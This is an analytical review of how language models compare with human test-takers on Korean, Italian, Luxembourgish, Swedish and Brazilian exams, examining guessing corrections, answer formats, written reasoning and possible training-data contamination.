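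In *P-CoT*, Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025) improved some scores in English without supplying any sound, by writing prompts as lessons in which a teacher takes a student through a few worked examples. They tested these prompts on 12 models. With a three-example lesson, GPT-4o's success rate at finding rhymes for common words rose from 73.0% to 86.0%, close to the human baseline of 86.4%. Three worked examples without the lesson format raised it only to 73.8%. A few examples can't teach a model how thousands of other words sound, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the knowledge it needed.

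English spelling makes this result less decisive, because *education* and *occupation* end in the same letters as well as the same sounds. The three-example lesson also barely improved GPT-4o's syllable counts, which were correct for 20.8% of sentences with a plain prompt and 22.2% with the lesson. When GPT-4o converted common words into phonetic symbols, the lesson raised its accuracy from 49.8% to 69.8%, but the ordinary examples raised it to 69.5%, so the gain may have come mainly from showing the model the expected notation.

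None of the three studies used KoGEM's questions, but they indicate that the models tested on KoGEM probably had some information about sound. They also cast doubt on how the KoGEM researchers divide the categories. Yue and colleagues argue that models can often answer questions about phonological rules from memorised knowledge, and they mention KoGEM as a benchmark that contains such questions. The KoGEM researchers classify these questions as needing experience rather than memory.

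### Room to reason

If models know pronunciations but fail to apply them in one step, reasoning models should do much better in phonology. In KoGEM, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview beat the same company's GPT-4o by 27 percentage points in phonology, 28 in morphology, 25 in syntax, 17 in semantics and 20 in norms. GPT-4o already got 72% of the semantics items right, which left less room for improvement there.

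On the log-odds scale, which allows for this, o1-preview's lead was 1.15 in phonology, 1.29 in morphology, 1.17 in syntax, 1.19 in semantics and 0.98 in norms. Each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The results show no sign that reasoning helped especially with sound, or that it was useless for norms. But the two models differ in more than the ability to reason at length, since OpenAI trained them differently and o1-preview may also have known more Korean grammar.

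The smaller models allow closer comparisons. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington made s1-32B by training Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 examples of reasoning. So few examples are unlikely to have taught it much about Korean. The Chinese company DeepSeek also made reasoning versions of Qwen models by training them on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, and the KoGEM researchers tested two of these. The table shows how many percentage points each reasoning model's accuracy was above or below that of the corresponding ordinary Qwen model.

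| Category | s1-32B | DeepSeek version, 32B | DeepSeek version, 14B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phonology | 13.6 | 9.9 | −0.5 |
| Morphology | 7.1 | 9.3 | −6.3 |
| Syntax | 4.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| Semantics | −0.3 | −1.3 | −4.4 |
| Norms | 4.5 | −5.5 | −1.4 |

Both of the larger models improved most on phonology. The s1-32B model gained 29 correct answers on the 213 phonology questions, or 13.6 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points on the other 1,311 questions. The difference between the two gains is about twice its standard error.

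The norms scores of s1-32B fit the same pattern. It answered ten more norms questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, with a net gain of six on standard pronunciation and four on romanisation, the two norms subcategories that depend on sound. On the other 166 norms questions, about spelling, standard words and loanwords, each model got 67 right. We would expect this if written steps help a model apply a pronunciation rule but cannot supply a spelling or standard word it never learned. However, the counts are small, and it is easy to find a pattern after looking at many subcategories.

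The smaller DeepSeek version did no better than the ordinary model in any category, so training on examples of reasoning does not always improve phonology scores. In the two cases where it did, the results support the idea that many phonology questions require applying rules, and that the ordinary models did badly on them partly because they answered too soon.

### Memory and the small gap in norms

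The researchers also argue that models do relatively well on norms because these questions rely on memorised facts. The gap between people and models is 16.7 points smaller on norms than on phonology (18.6 against 35.4). Nearly three-quarters of that difference comes from people doing worse on norms, where their score is 12.4 points lower (54.3% against 66.7%). The average model's score is only 4.4 points higher (35.7% against 31.3%).

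Even the models' small rise owes something to guessing. Of the 213 phonology items, 180 come from the exams with five options per question, whereas 194 of the 220 norms items come from the exams with four. Weighting by these numbers gives a chance level of 20.8% in phonology and 24.4% in norms. The correction for guessing then gives these scores:

| | Phonology (%) | Norms (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average model, raw | 31.3 | 35.7 |
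| Average model, corrected | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| People, raw | 66.7 | 54.3 |
| People, corrected | 58.0 | 39.6 |

After correction, the models' scores improve by less than two points, and more than 90% of the change in the gap comes from people's scores. The correction assumes random guessing, which is only approximately true of these models. HyperCLOVA HCX-003, from the Korean company Naver, chose the third option 29% of the time, although that option was the correct answer only 21.5% of the time. But such a bias is unlikely to hide a large advantage in norms.

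Averages can hide differences between models, especially when many of them score close to chance. GPT-4o scored much higher in norms (58.6%) than in phonology (44.6%), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally badly in both (46.8% and 47.4%). HyperCLOVA HCX-003, whose training data was mainly Korean, scored 48.2% in norms, slightly ahead of Claude, although Claude was 15 points better on KoGEM as a whole. It also matched GPT-4o on questions about which words are standard, with 18 of 27 correct. These results fit an explanation based on recall, since what a model can recall depends on its training data, but they do not support the broader claim that norms are easy for models.

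The norms gap also depends on how *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM* classifies the 36 standard-pronunciation items, where people had one of their largest leads. Moving those items into phonology would reduce the norms gap to about 15.5 points and leave the phonology gap almost unchanged at about 35. That would strengthen the researchers' case by widening the contrast between questions about sound and questions about written conventions.

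Without that change, the gap in norms differs little from the gaps in semantics and morphology. The difference between the norms and morphology gaps equals about three questions in a category the size of norms. Comparisons within norms are even less certain because loanwords and romanisation have 18 items each and a mixed group has only seven.

The vocabulary results are better evidence for the role of memory. The researchers also see vocabulary as a test of memorised knowledge, and it was the average model's best subcategory. GPT-4o outscored people on it by more than seven points.

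The models may also have memorised the questions themselves. The source exams are public, and some are three decades old, so they may well have been in the training data. The researchers accept that they cannot rule this out, but argue that memorised data alone is unlikely to have produced the result, because they found consistent patterns across 27 varied models.

A consistent pattern across different companies' models is weak evidence against contamination, because the companies train on much of the same public text. If Korean exam papers and answer keys are on the web, many models may have been trained on the same ones. Comparing results on questions published before and after each model's training data ended would be more informative.

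The scores by exam give some reason to doubt that remembered questions were a major influence. The average model scored lowest on the CSAT (33.2%), even though this is the university entrance exam and its questions attract wide attention. These questions may be harder, so the low score does not show that the models had never seen them. Contamination would also have to affect some categories more than others to explain why the gaps differ. In norms, the average model scored low, so there is little success for contamination to explain.

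### Who answered the questions

Most of the change between phonology and norms comes from the human scores, and the phonology scores come largely from a different group of people than the norms scores. The high-school practice exams and the CSAT, whose human scores come from students who sat the exams, supplied 85% of the phonology items but 12% of the norms items. The civil service exams, whose human scores come from paid volunteers, supplied 70% of the norms items and 7% of the phonology items.

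| Exams | Phonology items | Norms items | Average model (%) | People (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-school practice exams and CSAT | 180 | 26 | 38.3 | 69.1 | 30.8 |
| High School Qualification Exam | 18 | 40 | 56.5 | 78.6 | 22.1 |
| Civil service exams | 15 | 154 | 37.7 | 50.1 | 12.4 |

The average model did about as well on the civil service exams as on the practice exams and CSAT, but people scored 19 points lower. The volunteers were already civil servants with no new exam to pass, so they had less reason than the students to revise grammar. The researchers did try to keep them attentive, for example by asking for a short reason for each answer.

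Payment alone cannot explain the low scores. The first-year university students who answered the High School Qualification Exam questions were also paid volunteers, and they scored higher than any other human group. But they had studied the material recently, and the questions were easy enough that the models' average score was also highest on them.

The practice exam results hint at how much preparation matters. The average model scored 36.6% on both the second-year and third-year papers, which suggests that they were about equally hard. Second-year students scored 61.6%, while third-year students, who were closer to the university entrance exam, scored 72.5%. An extra year of study may account for much of that 11-point difference. However, this assumes that papers equally hard for models are equally hard for students, which may not be true.

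The numbers of items also make it possible to estimate how large each gap would be if the category of a question made no difference within an exam. Each exam then has a single gap, and the predicted gap for a category is a weighted average:

predicted gap = Σ (items from the exam × gap on the exam) / total items in the category

The sum includes all nine exam papers for which the researchers report scores, with the practice exams separated by school year and the civil service exams by level and by national or local government.

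| Category | Actual gap (points) | Gap predicted from the mix of exams (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phonology | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Syntax | 25.8 | 26.9 |
| Morphology | 19.9 | 26.4 |
| Semantics | 19.5 | 24.0 |
| Norms | 18.6 | 16.3 |

Based on the mix of exams alone, the predicted gap is 12.5 points smaller in norms than in phonology. The actual difference was 16.7 points, so the exams and the people who took them could account for about three-quarters of it. The predictions are approximate because the human scores may not cover every item.

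Phonology still stands out, with a gap more than six points larger than predicted, mainly because the models scored lower on it than on other questions from the same exams. The gap in norms was also slightly larger than predicted. On this measure, norms were not a particular strength of the models, which did relatively well in morphology and semantics.

The calculation may hide a real advantage in norms, because norms items make up 37% of the civil service exams. If models do relatively well on these items, that would shrink the gap for those exams and therefore the predicted gap. But the figures limit how large this advantage could be. If the norms gap within the civil service exams were no larger than those exams' overall gap of 12.4 points, the other 66 norms items would need an average gap of about 33 points. The gap across all questions from the same papers as those 66 items, weighted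 in the same way, is about 25 points.

The exams differ both in their questions and in who took them, and the published scores cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same people both kinds of question. But the civil service exams have only 15 phonology items, so the researchers would also need to give their volunteers the students' phonology questions.

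## Italian school tests: grammar, spelling and reading

Models scored lowest on spelling in Italian school tests, whereas in the Korean exams they came closest to people on official norms, which include spelling. INVALSI, Italy's national institute for evaluating schools, has tested pupils since the 2005–06 school year. Its Italian-language tests combine reading passages with questions on grammar, vocabulary and spelling. In *Disce aut Deficere*, Mercorio, Mezzanzanica and colleagues (2024) turned some of these tests into a benchmark and evaluated 17 models on it.

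### How the benchmark works

The researchers chose ten tests with 409 questions, from grade 2 (pupils of about seven) to grade 13 (the last year of high school). They avoided tests that relied on images. Where a task asked pupils to underline a word or draw a line between two groups, they rewrote it as multiple choice.

Of the 409 questions, 334 are ordinary multiple choice, usually with four options. Another 38 are tables in which the pupil classifies several words or statements (six on average). A table counts as correct only if every part is right. For most of the rest, the pupil must give a specific answer without being offered options.

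The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, open models from Meta and Mistral, and three models adapted to or trained on Italian. None was a reasoning model. The prompt contained no solved examples and required the letter of the answer in square brackets.

Human scores were available for only seven tests: one each in grades 2, 8 and 10, and two each in grades 5 and 6. Their median was 59.8%. These scores are for whole tests, and only the models' results are broken down by question type, so the gap between models and pupils on spelling or syntax cannot be calculated.

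### Scores by question type

In *A Benchmark to Evaluate LLMs’ Proficiency on Italian Student Competencies*, Mercorio, Mezzanzanica and colleagues (2025) tested 17 mostly newer models on nearly the same questions. This table shows both sets of results as percentages, with the number of questions from 2024.

| Question type | Questions | Average model, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | Average model, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 |
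|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reconstructing the meaning of a text | 179 | 71.3 | 91.6 | 79.3 | 92.7 |
| Finding information in a text | 108 | 68.2 | 91.7 | 77.3 | 94.4 |
| Evaluating a text's content or form | 33 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Vocabulary and word meaning | 29 | 51.7 | 82.8 | 61.9 | 96.6 |
| Morphology | 24 | 52.5 | 75.0 | 60.3 | 87.5 |
| Syntax | 19 | 52.0 | 89.5 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
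| Word formation | 7 | 61.3 | 100.0 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Punctuation and links between sentences | 6 | 63.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 100.0 |
| Spelling | 4 | 8.8 | 50.0 | 8.8 | 50.0 |

In 2024 the average model got 70% of the reading questions right and 52% of the questions about language. By 2025 the best of the models that replaced them did nearly as well on language as on reading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered every syntax question correctly. It scored slightly lower on morphology than on reconstructing meaning, a difference of about one question out of 24.

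In 2025, smaller models were still better at reconstructing meaning than at syntax or morphology. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% on reconstructing meaning, 39% on syntax and 25% on morphology. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B scored 93%, 94% and 83%.

### Scores by grade

Across all formats, the average 2024 model scored 78% on the grade 2 tests, 60% in grade 10 and 53% in grade 13. Its grade 2 score was well above the human median and its grade 13 score was below it, although the median includes no grade 13 results.

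A single median is a poor standard for six age groups. A separate study, *The Invalsi Benchmarks* (Puccetti, Cassese and Esuli, 2024), gives pupils' accuracy on multiple-choice questions by grade, with tens of thousands of pupils per grade each year. The next table compares those figures with the multiple-choice scores from *Disce aut Deficere*.

| Grade | Average model, 2024 (%) | Pupils (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
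| 2 | 82.2 | 56 |
| 5 | 78.1 | 63 |
| 6 | 70.5 | 57 |
| 8 | 71.1 | 68 |
| 10 | 67.0 | 63 |
| 13 | 62.2 | no data |

The two columns cover different selections of questions, and the pupils' selection includes some questions with images, so the differences are approximate. The models' lead shrinks from about 26 points in grade 2 to 4 points in grade 10. Pupils' scores do not fall as the models' do, because examiners write each test for the age group that takes it, while the models took all of them. Puccetti and colleagues found the same downward trend for every model they tested on a larger set of 1,117 Italian questions.

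### A question about the letter *h*

One of the four spelling questions asks where the letter *h* belongs in this sentence, and tells pupils to write it in a box only if it is needed:

□avevo perso l'autobus così arrivai tardi □a scuola

The sentence means "I had missed the bus, so I arrived late at school." Italians do not pronounce *h*, so saying the sentence aloud does not help. Four present-tense forms of "to have" begin with *h* (*ho*, *hai*, *ha* and *hanno*), but the past form *avevo* ("I had") does not. The word in the second gap is *a* ("at" or "to"), which sounds the same as *ha* ("has"). The correct answer is to leave both boxes empty.

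For the models, the researchers put two asterisks in place of a box and asked whether the letter was "necessary" or "not necessary" there. Across the four spelling questions, the 17 models from 2024 gave six correct answers out of a possible 68, and 13 of the models got none right. The 2025 group also gave six correct answers.

### Do these questions need explicit rules?

Mercorio and colleagues argue that syntax and morphology require a precise grasp of rules. They think models can write grammatical Italian but have trouble when a task requires explicit knowledge of those rules or more reasoning. Reading questions suit models better because their training teaches them to draw inferences from long contexts.

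The vocabulary scores count against this explanation. Questions about relations between word meanings depend mostly on recall, yet the average model did no better on them (51.7%) than on syntax (52.0%) or morphology (52.5%). A simpler description is that models did better when given a passage that contained most of what they needed. When the passage didn't supply the knowledge, it made little difference whether that knowledge was a rule or a fact.

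The *h* question does not strictly require a rule either. A pupil can reason that past forms of "to have" take no *h*, or can simply remember how *avevo* looks, so the label "spelling" is little help in working out which strategy a pupil used. In *La competenza ortografica nelle prove INVALSI*, Lo Duca and Toth analyse INVALSI's spelling questions up to 2019 based on the different strategies people use when they write.

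*Avevo* is so common that the larger models surely saw its spelling many times in their training data. They probably had difficulty using that knowledge to answer a question about it. Kim and Lee's small models had a similar problem with the sounds of words, which influenced their choice between *a* and *an* but not their answers to direct questions about sounds.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning before answering helps. In slides from January 2025, also titled *Disce aut deficere*, Mercorio, Mezzanzanica and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini solved a question of this type, on which Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo had great difficulty. This result covers only one model and one question, and it fits more than one explanation. Writing out steps could help a model apply a rule, but it could also let the model write both *avevo* and *havevo* and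 choose the one that looks right.

### Tokens instead of letters

Another possible cause is that models receive text as tokens, not letters. A common word may be a single token, and the model has to learn from its training data which letters that token contains. It can therefore write a word correctly and still make mistakes when asked about its letters. In the *h* question, the asterisks in front of *avevo* might also produce an unusual sequence of tokens, and *havevo* might split quite differently from *avevo*.

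Indirect evidence suggests that models handle letters poorly in Italian. In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), a collection of tests from many research groups, four models answered crossword clues with and without being told how many letters the answer had. The letter count helps human solvers rule out words, but it generally did not help the models. In rebuses, a type of word puzzle, it made Llama 3.1 70B more likely to give words of the right length (49% instead of 42%), but the model did not solve more definitions.

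However, the *h* question requires much less knowledge of letters than a crossword does, because a model only has to choose a very common word over a misspelling. The reasoning model o1-mini also reads tokens, so tokens do not make the question impossible. Showing models both sentences in full and asking which is correct would be a direct test. If they reliably chose *avevo*, the problem would be the boxes and asterisks, not their knowledge of spelling. Neither INVALSI study by Mercorio's group reports such a test.

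Tokens are also unlikely to explain the low syntax scores. For example, some syntax and verb questions ask how two events relate in time, and the answer does not depend on individual letters.

### Answer format and scoring

Weighted by the number of questions in each grade, the average model of 2024 got 72% of the ordinary multiple-choice questions right but only 31% of the tables. The rule that every part must be correct explains much of this. With six parts and independent errors, a model that gets 82.4% of the parts right completes a table correctly only 31% of the time:

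0.824⁶ ≈ 0.31

If grammar questions were more often set as tables, that alone would make them look harder. One of the sample tables tests grammar by having pupils identify the nouns in a sentence, but Mercorio and colleagues do not say how many of the 38 tables concern grammar. If all 38 were among the 89 questions about language, the difference in format would lower the score on those questions by about 17 points relative to reading. The actual gap is 18 points. The true number is probably smaller, because INVALSI also uses tables to test reading. One reading table has young pupils identify which statements describe a little octopus before he talks to the Ocean and which describe him afterwards.

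The larger benchmark gives better evidence about format. Puccetti and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers, so a model could not lose marks by replying in the wrong style. Llama 3.1 70B was right on 90% of multiple-choice questions and 75% of binary ones, such as true or false. Pupils scored 62% and 70%. Guessing would earn about 25% on the first format and 44% on the second, and the correction for guessing gives these figures:

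| | Multiple choice, corrected (%) | Binary, corrected (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87 | 55 |
| Pupils | 49 | 46 |

Pupils did about equally well on both formats, while the model did much worse on binary questions. The rewritten *h* question also asks for binary choices, which may have made it harder for models than an ordinary four-option spelling question. The binary questions may also differ from the others in content, and the pupils' figures again cover a different selection.

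Scoring problems could reverse the order of question types. In 2024, GPT-4o appeared to be much better at syntax (89.5%) than at reconstructing the meaning of a text (69.8%). In 79 of its 625 responses, it had copied the word "letter" in brackets from the instruction instead of giving an actual letter. OpenAI's filters had also blocked questions about two stories, one of them a tale by the children's author Gianni Rodari about a tyrant, because they flagged the text as violent or harassing. In the 2025 results, GPT-4o's syntax score was almost unchanged at 88.9%, but it scored 93.8% on reconstructing meaning, which suggests that its apparent weakness in reading had mostly come from the test procedure.

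The spelling result also rests on only four questions. A model that could answer half of all such questions would still get all four wrong one time in 16. Testing 17 models does not solve this, because they all answered the same four. The result is therefore weak evidence about Italian spelling in general, though it is good evidence that these four questions were hard for models. Syntax has 19 questions, so one answer changes a model's score by more than five percentage points.

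### Luxembourgish language exams

A study of Luxembourgish, a much smaller language, has larger and more evenly sized groups of questions. In *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams*, Lothritz and Cabot (2025) gave 45 models 630 questions from official language exams. The exams have six levels, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (highly proficient), with about 26 questions per subject at each level. One of the researchers converted the open questions to multiple choice, and the models read transcripts of the listening exercises. These are the scores of four large models, in per cent.

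| Model | Vocabulary | Grammar | Reading | Conversation transcripts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 81.8 | 88.4 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 73.9 | 84.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o | 89.7 | 71.5 | 84.5 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.5 | 43.6 | 62.6 | 53.5 |

As in the Italian tests, grammar was harder than reading. However, scores were highest in vocabulary, whereas in the Italian tests the average model scored about the same on vocabulary as on syntax. There are no human scores for comparison.

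Lothritz and Cabot attribute much of the difficulty with grammar to nearly identical answer options. One question asks for the right form of "frozen over" in a sentence about skating on ponds, and the options include *zougefruer*, *zougefruerene* and *zougefruerenen*. A model has to know the correct ending and also tell very similar strings of letters apart, so a wrong answer could reflect a weakness in either.

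Some recall questions were also hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 86% of the vocabulary questions about nouns right but only 43% of those about idioms. The researchers suggest that models do worse on words and expressions they cannot infer from other languages. If so, the amount of Luxembourgish in the training data would matter even for questions that don't require applying a rule.

Some scores probably reflect the required answer format more than knowledge of Italian. Llama 3.1 70B got 2.6% of the reading questions right, far below chance, while the much smaller 8B version got 50.3%. The researchers counted a reply as invalid if they could not match it to one of the options.

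Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on vocabulary than on grammar at A1 (100% against 81%), but lower at C2, the highest level (64% against 73%). The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered every C2 vocabulary and grammar question correctly, but scored only 73% on C2 reading.

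## The Swedish entrance exam: vocabulary and mathematics answered without working

Sweden's university entrance exam has separate vocabulary and mathematics sections, and everyone who takes it answers both. This avoids a problem with the Korean grammar scores, where mostly different people answered the phonology and norms questions. GPT-4o got every Swedish vocabulary question right but, by the published figures, fewer than half of the mathematics questions. However, the researchers did not let it write out any calculations.

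The exam is called Högskoleprovet in Swedish and SweSAT in English. Since 1977 it has been an alternative to school grades when a course has more applicants than places, according to Umeå University's *About the SweSAT*. People can take it as often as they like, and only their best valid result counts.

### The six sections

*SweSAT-1.0* (Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 867 multiple-choice questions from eight sittings between 2020 and 2024. The benchmark leaves out the English reading section, the section on diagrams, tables and maps, and any other question that needed a figure.

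| Section | Task | Items | Options per item |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Vocabulary | Choose a synonym | 160 | 5 |
| Sentence completion | Fill the gaps in a text | 160 | 4 |
| Reading | Draw conclusions from a passage | 160 | 4 |
| Mathematical problems | Solve problems in algebra, geometry, statistics and similar topics | 157 | 4 |
| Quantitative comparisons | Decide which of two quantities is larger | 140 | 4 |
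| Data sufficiency | Decide whether there is enough information to solve a problem | 90 | 5 |

An English equivalent of a vocabulary question might ask which word is closest in meaning to *candid*: *sweet*, *frank*, *hidden*, *brief* or *bright*. A test-taker can't calculate the answer and must either remember what *candid* means or guess, perhaps after ruling out some options.

One data-sufficiency question asks for the mean of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and gives two statements:

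1. The mean of *a* + 5 and *b* + 9 is 10.5.
2. The mean of *a*, *b* − 1 and 3 is 3.

The test-taker must decide whether the mean can be found from the first statement only, the second only, both together, either one by itself, or not at all. The first gives *a* + *b* + 14 = 21 and the second gives *a* + *b* + 2 = 9. In both cases *a* + *b* = 7, so the mean is 3.5 and each statement is enough by itself. A practised test-taker may notice that each statement fixes the sum of *a* and *b* and skip the arithmetic, but still has to check both statements.

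### How models and people scored

Kurfalı and colleagues point out that real test-takers' results are public, but do not compare them with the models' results. Two reports by Wikström, Laukaityte and Lyrén, *Högskoleprovet våren och hösten 2023* (2024) and *Högskoleprovet våren och hösten 2024* (2025), give test-takers' average score in each section. The table compares the mean of these averages, from the six sittings between spring 2022 and spring 2024, with the scores of GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27b, an open model from Google.

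| Section | GPT-4o (%) | Gemma-2-27b (%) | People (%) | Gap, GPT-4o (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vocabulary | 100.0 | 91.6 | 53.6 | −46.4 |
| Sentence completion | 99.4 | 90.9 | 54.9 | −44.5 |
| Reading | 92.5 | 90.6 | 54.7 | −37.8 |
| Mathematical problems | 47.4 | 37.5 | 56.5 | 9.1 |
| Quantitative comparisons | 45.6 | 36.3 | 56.6 | 11.0 |
| Data sufficiency | 45.8 | 32.3 | 55.1 | 9.3 |

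The human results cover about 260,000 completed tests, including repeat attempts. They do not exactly match the benchmark, because they include questions with figures and leave out the 2020 and 2021 sittings.

People scored between 53% and 57% in every section, so nearly all the variation in the gap comes from the models. In KoGEM, by contrast, most of the difference between phonology and norms came from the human scores. Human scores on the Swedish exam are probably even partly because the examiners try out every question on test-takers before using it. The even scores don't mean that vocabulary and mathematics are equally hard in general.

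The gaps would also be different for a different group of people. In spring 2024, test-takers aged 20 or under averaged 51% on the verbal half of the exam and 56% on the quantitative half. Those aged 40 or over averaged 73% and 50%. Wikström and colleagues found that vocabulary scores rose clearly with age, and they note that people's vocabulary generally grows over time. One would expect this of a test of recall. The older group was only about 2% of test-takers, so the averages in the table mostly describe people around 20.

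GPT-4o's quantitative scores may be too low because of the questions with figures. Eight full exams contain 192 mathematical problems, 160 comparisons and 96 data-sufficiency questions, of which the benchmark keeps 157, 140 and 90. But GPT-4o's percentages fit the full exam totals. For example, its 47.4% on mathematical problems matches 91 correct answers out of 192, but no whole number out of 157.

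If the researchers counted the omitted questions as wrong, GPT-4o got about 58%, 52% and 49% of the remaining questions right in the three sections. That would put it slightly ahead of people on mathematical problems and 4 to 6 points behind on the other two. The weakest models' scores also suggest that omitted questions were counted as wrong, because seven of the 11 models averaged only 19% on mathematical problems, where guessing should give 25%. But the researchers also discarded any reply that was not a valid letter, which could also explain such low scores.

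GPT-4o's quantitative score was close to that of an ordinary test-taker by either count. Its overall accuracy on these sections was 46% or 54%, equivalent to 37 or 43 correct answers out of 80. Half of those who sat the exam in October 2025 got 43 or fewer right on the quantitative half, according to Umeå University's *Kvantitativ del högskoleprovet 2025-10-19* (2025).

### One token per answer

Kurfalı and colleagues told the models to reply with only the letter of the correct option, and they cut off every reply after one token, so a model had to finish any calculation before it produced that token. KoGEM's 100-character limit, by contrast, left room for a short explanation.

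In the question about the mean of *a* and *b*, the model would have to simplify two equations, judge whether each was sufficient, and match the result to one of five letters, all in one pass through its network and without writing down intermediate results such as *a* + *b* = 7. People could make notes on paper, and they had 55 minutes for each booklet of 40 questions, or about 80 seconds per question. According to Wikström and colleagues, many test-takers find that tight, so some of their errors probably come from lack of time.

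The one-token rule matters much less for vocabulary than for mathematics. A model that has learned that *candid* means *frank* can recall that in one step, without storing a partial result. GPT-4o answered every vocabulary question correctly, so written working could not have raised its score. Gemma-2-27b missed about 8% of them and might have answered a few more correctly by writing out possible meanings.

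Reading may fall between vocabulary and mathematics. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 97.5% on vocabulary but 84.4% on reading, where a question can require combining several parts of a passage. But Gemma-2-27b scored about the same on both, so the evidence is mixed.

Kurfalı and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were particularly challenging but still conclude that the models "struggle with reasoning tasks in Swedish". The scores support a narrower conclusion, that the models were poor at mathematics when they had to answer in one step.

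GPT-4o's quantitative scores were about 50 points below its verbal ones. The Swedish language is unlikely to be the main cause of this gap, because GPT-4o was almost perfect on two of the Swedish verbal sections. Even a very small model may lose much less than 50 points when questions are in Swedish. On the medical questions in *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026), LFM2.5-1.2B scored about 14 points lower in Swedish than in English, and less than one point lower after training on Swedish examples of reasoning.

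### How much written working helps

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) measured the effect of written working by testing each model with and without it on 339 mathematics questions from the Korean entrance exam, set between 2014 and 2025. It removed the answer options, so models could gain almost nothing by guessing. The table shows accuracy and average response length.

| Model | Answer only (%) | With reasoning (%) | Tokens, answer only | Tokens, with reasoning |
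|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.8 | 93.2 | 13 | 6,587 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3 | 87.6 | 7 | 3,617 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 6.5 | 54.6 | 5 | 3,703 |

Judged only on their scores with reasoning off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 would have looked almost incapable of school mathematics. Their answer-only scores on the Korean questions were far below GPT-4o's 47.4% on the Swedish mathematical problems, although both models are newer. But the Korean questions typically need several steps, while the Swedish ones offer four options, so random guessing would average 25%. A low score without working is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do with working.

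GPT-4o might not have scored 90% on the Swedish questions even if it had been allowed to write out its working. It is not a reasoning model, and how much working helps varies. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct still got almost half of the Korean questions wrong after writing thousands of tokens for each.

A reasoning model's scores on the Swedish quantitative sections would help to settle the matter, but none seem to have been published. In 2025 a team at a Linköping University hackathon tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini and four ordinary models on verbal questions only. *LLMs vs. SweSAT* (GitHub user oscarhoffmann3487, 2025) reported that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently did better than the other three, including o1-mini. That fits the idea that working adds little to vocabulary and sentence completion, but the evidence is weak, because o1-mini is also a small model and may have known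 fewer Swedish words. The best models of 2026 earned full marks on the Korean entrance exam, so the Swedish mathematics would probably not give them much trouble.

### Could the models have remembered the answers?

The Swedish examiners publish the questions and the answer key after every sitting, so both may have been in the models' training data. Kurfalı and colleagues argue that contamination had no effect, because each model's accuracy varied little from year to year, with an average standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points.

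But stable scores are evidence against contamination only if some of the questions are too recent to be in the model's training data. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and the April 2024 exam is the only one in the benchmark that is clearly later. If a model's training data included all the earlier exams, its scores on them could be uniformly inflated and just as stable.

The variation is also about as large as chance alone would produce. The benchmark has about 108 questions per sitting, and a model that gets 70% of them right on average will typically score about 4 percentage points above or below that on a single sitting, or about 3 points when averaged over two sittings. This variation would make an advantage of a few points on leaked papers hard to detect. Rewording the questions would test for memorisation more directly.

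The vocabulary questions were especially likely to have been in GPT-4o's training data. *SweSAT Högskoleprovet ordförståelse 1.1*, a set made for testing language models, contains 822 vocabulary questions from the exam, with answers. It covers the years 2006 to 2021, which overlap with the start of the benchmark. Språkbanken, the Swedish language bank at the University of Gothenburg, had the set in its catalogue by March 2023, before GPT-4o's training data ended. Each question gives one word and five alternatives, with no passage to consult, so it tests recall fairly directly if the test-taker has not seen it before. A model trained on the set may instead have memorised the questions and their answers.

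The recommended score for the vocabulary set is (accuracy − 1/5)/(4/5), which corrects for guessing among five options. On this scale GPT-4o's 100% stays at 100%, Gemma-2-27b's 91.6% becomes 89%, and people's 53.6% becomes 42%. The correction assumes random guessing, which is a poor assumption for some models. GPT-SW3-20b, a model trained mainly on Nordic languages and English, got 21.6% of the vocabulary questions right, barely above the 20% expected by chance. It also tended to alternate between options A and D across the exam, so its score may be due more to a failure to follow the instructions than to a poor Swedish vocabulary.

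GPT-4o's perfect vocabulary score suggests that it did not depend on remembered questions. The score includes all 20 questions from April 2024, which were new when the examiners set them. A model with a true accuracy of 86% on unseen questions would get all 20 right only about one time in 20. GPT-4o's real vocabulary was therefore probably very good, unless OpenAI added later material when it refined the model.

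The low mathematics score also suggests that GPT-4o had not memorised the published answer keys. The keys cover every section, and a model that remembered the letter for a question could give it without working. If GPT-4o had memorised them, the one-token rule should not have lowered its mathematics score so much. This does not rule out contamination of the vocabulary questions alone, which circulated as a separate dataset.

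## Brazilian entrance exams: mathematics and national knowledge from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of the questions about Brazil in two universities' entrance exams, but only 45% of the questions that needed mathematical reasoning. Two years later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 correctly answered 94% of the mathematics questions in another set of Brazilian exams. Models had clearly improved, but the two benchmarks used different questions, models and human groups, so comparing their scores is a poor way to measure the size of the improvement.

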